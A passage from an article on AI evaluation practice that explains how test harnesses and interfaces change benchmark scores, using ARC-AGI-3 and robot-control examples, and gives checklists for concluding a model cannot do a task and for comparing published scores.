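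*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a smaller example from robot control. One of OpenAI's Astra models had to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in 10 of 10 with new controls that let it change the speed and send several commands at once. Both versions allowed the same number of calls to the model. If the controls made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

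The same article reports that nine models controlled the same simulated humanoid robot, and none put any laundry into a washing machine. When every model fails through the same interface, the evaluator can't tell whether the task is beyond the models or the controls are at fault.

Before writing that a model cannot do a task, an evaluator should have done the following:

1. Confirm that the interface works. The model should pass a few trivial tasks through it, and the log should show few rejected calls, cut-off replies or runs that ended without a submission.
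2. Read a complete request from late in a failed run and check whether it still contains what the model had learned. This would have exposed the missing reasoning in ARC-AGI-3.
3. Apply the provider's recommended settings for tool calls, reasoning and context. OpenAI, for instance, recommends its newer Responses API, retained reasoning and compaction.
4. Try at least one substantially different harness, such as the maker's own. The evaluator should adjust it on separate tasks.
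5. Raise the limits on reasoning, turns and money until the score stops rising. This can't replace a change of harness: Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness and 96.7% with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter.
6. Make several attempts at each task. One genuine success disproves a claim that the model can never do it.

Human success isn't enough to show that an interface is adequate for models. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but they use their own memory between moves, so their results don't show how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning.

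If the model still fails, the conclusion should name the conditions, for example "failed all 40 tasks in three harnesses with up to 200 turns". ARC Prize's Standard results show what models can do with a minimal harness, so a better result with a different harness doesn't contradict them. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This is the developer's own claim about a complete system, but if it holds, the 30% isn't a limit on what Opus 5 can do inside a larger agent.

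### Deciding whether two scores are comparable

Someone with two published scores can start from their records, including the tasks, the scorer, the limits and the effort level.

1. If the records match in everything but the model, compare the scores, allowing for chance. The result holds for that harness.
2. If the records differ in one known respect, rerun a sample. The best version runs both models under both settings on about 100 of the same tasks. If one model leads clearly under both, the ranking is fairly safe; if the lead changes hands, publish both results and don't name a winner. If only one model is still available, run it under the other's setting. For Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, running Astra in the Standard harness reduced the apparent lead from 92 points to 55. A run of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same semi-private games would complete the comparison.
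3. If the records differ in several known respects, run both models again in one harness and ignore the old scores. Subtracting a harness effect from another study doesn't work, because the effect can be 36 points at one effort level and 81 at another, even for the same model.
4. If the differences are unknown, do not rank the models. Report each score with the name of the complete system and whatever settings the source gives. A wide gap is no reason to make an exception, since Claude Opus 4.6 differs from itself by 21.8 points on Terminal-Bench.
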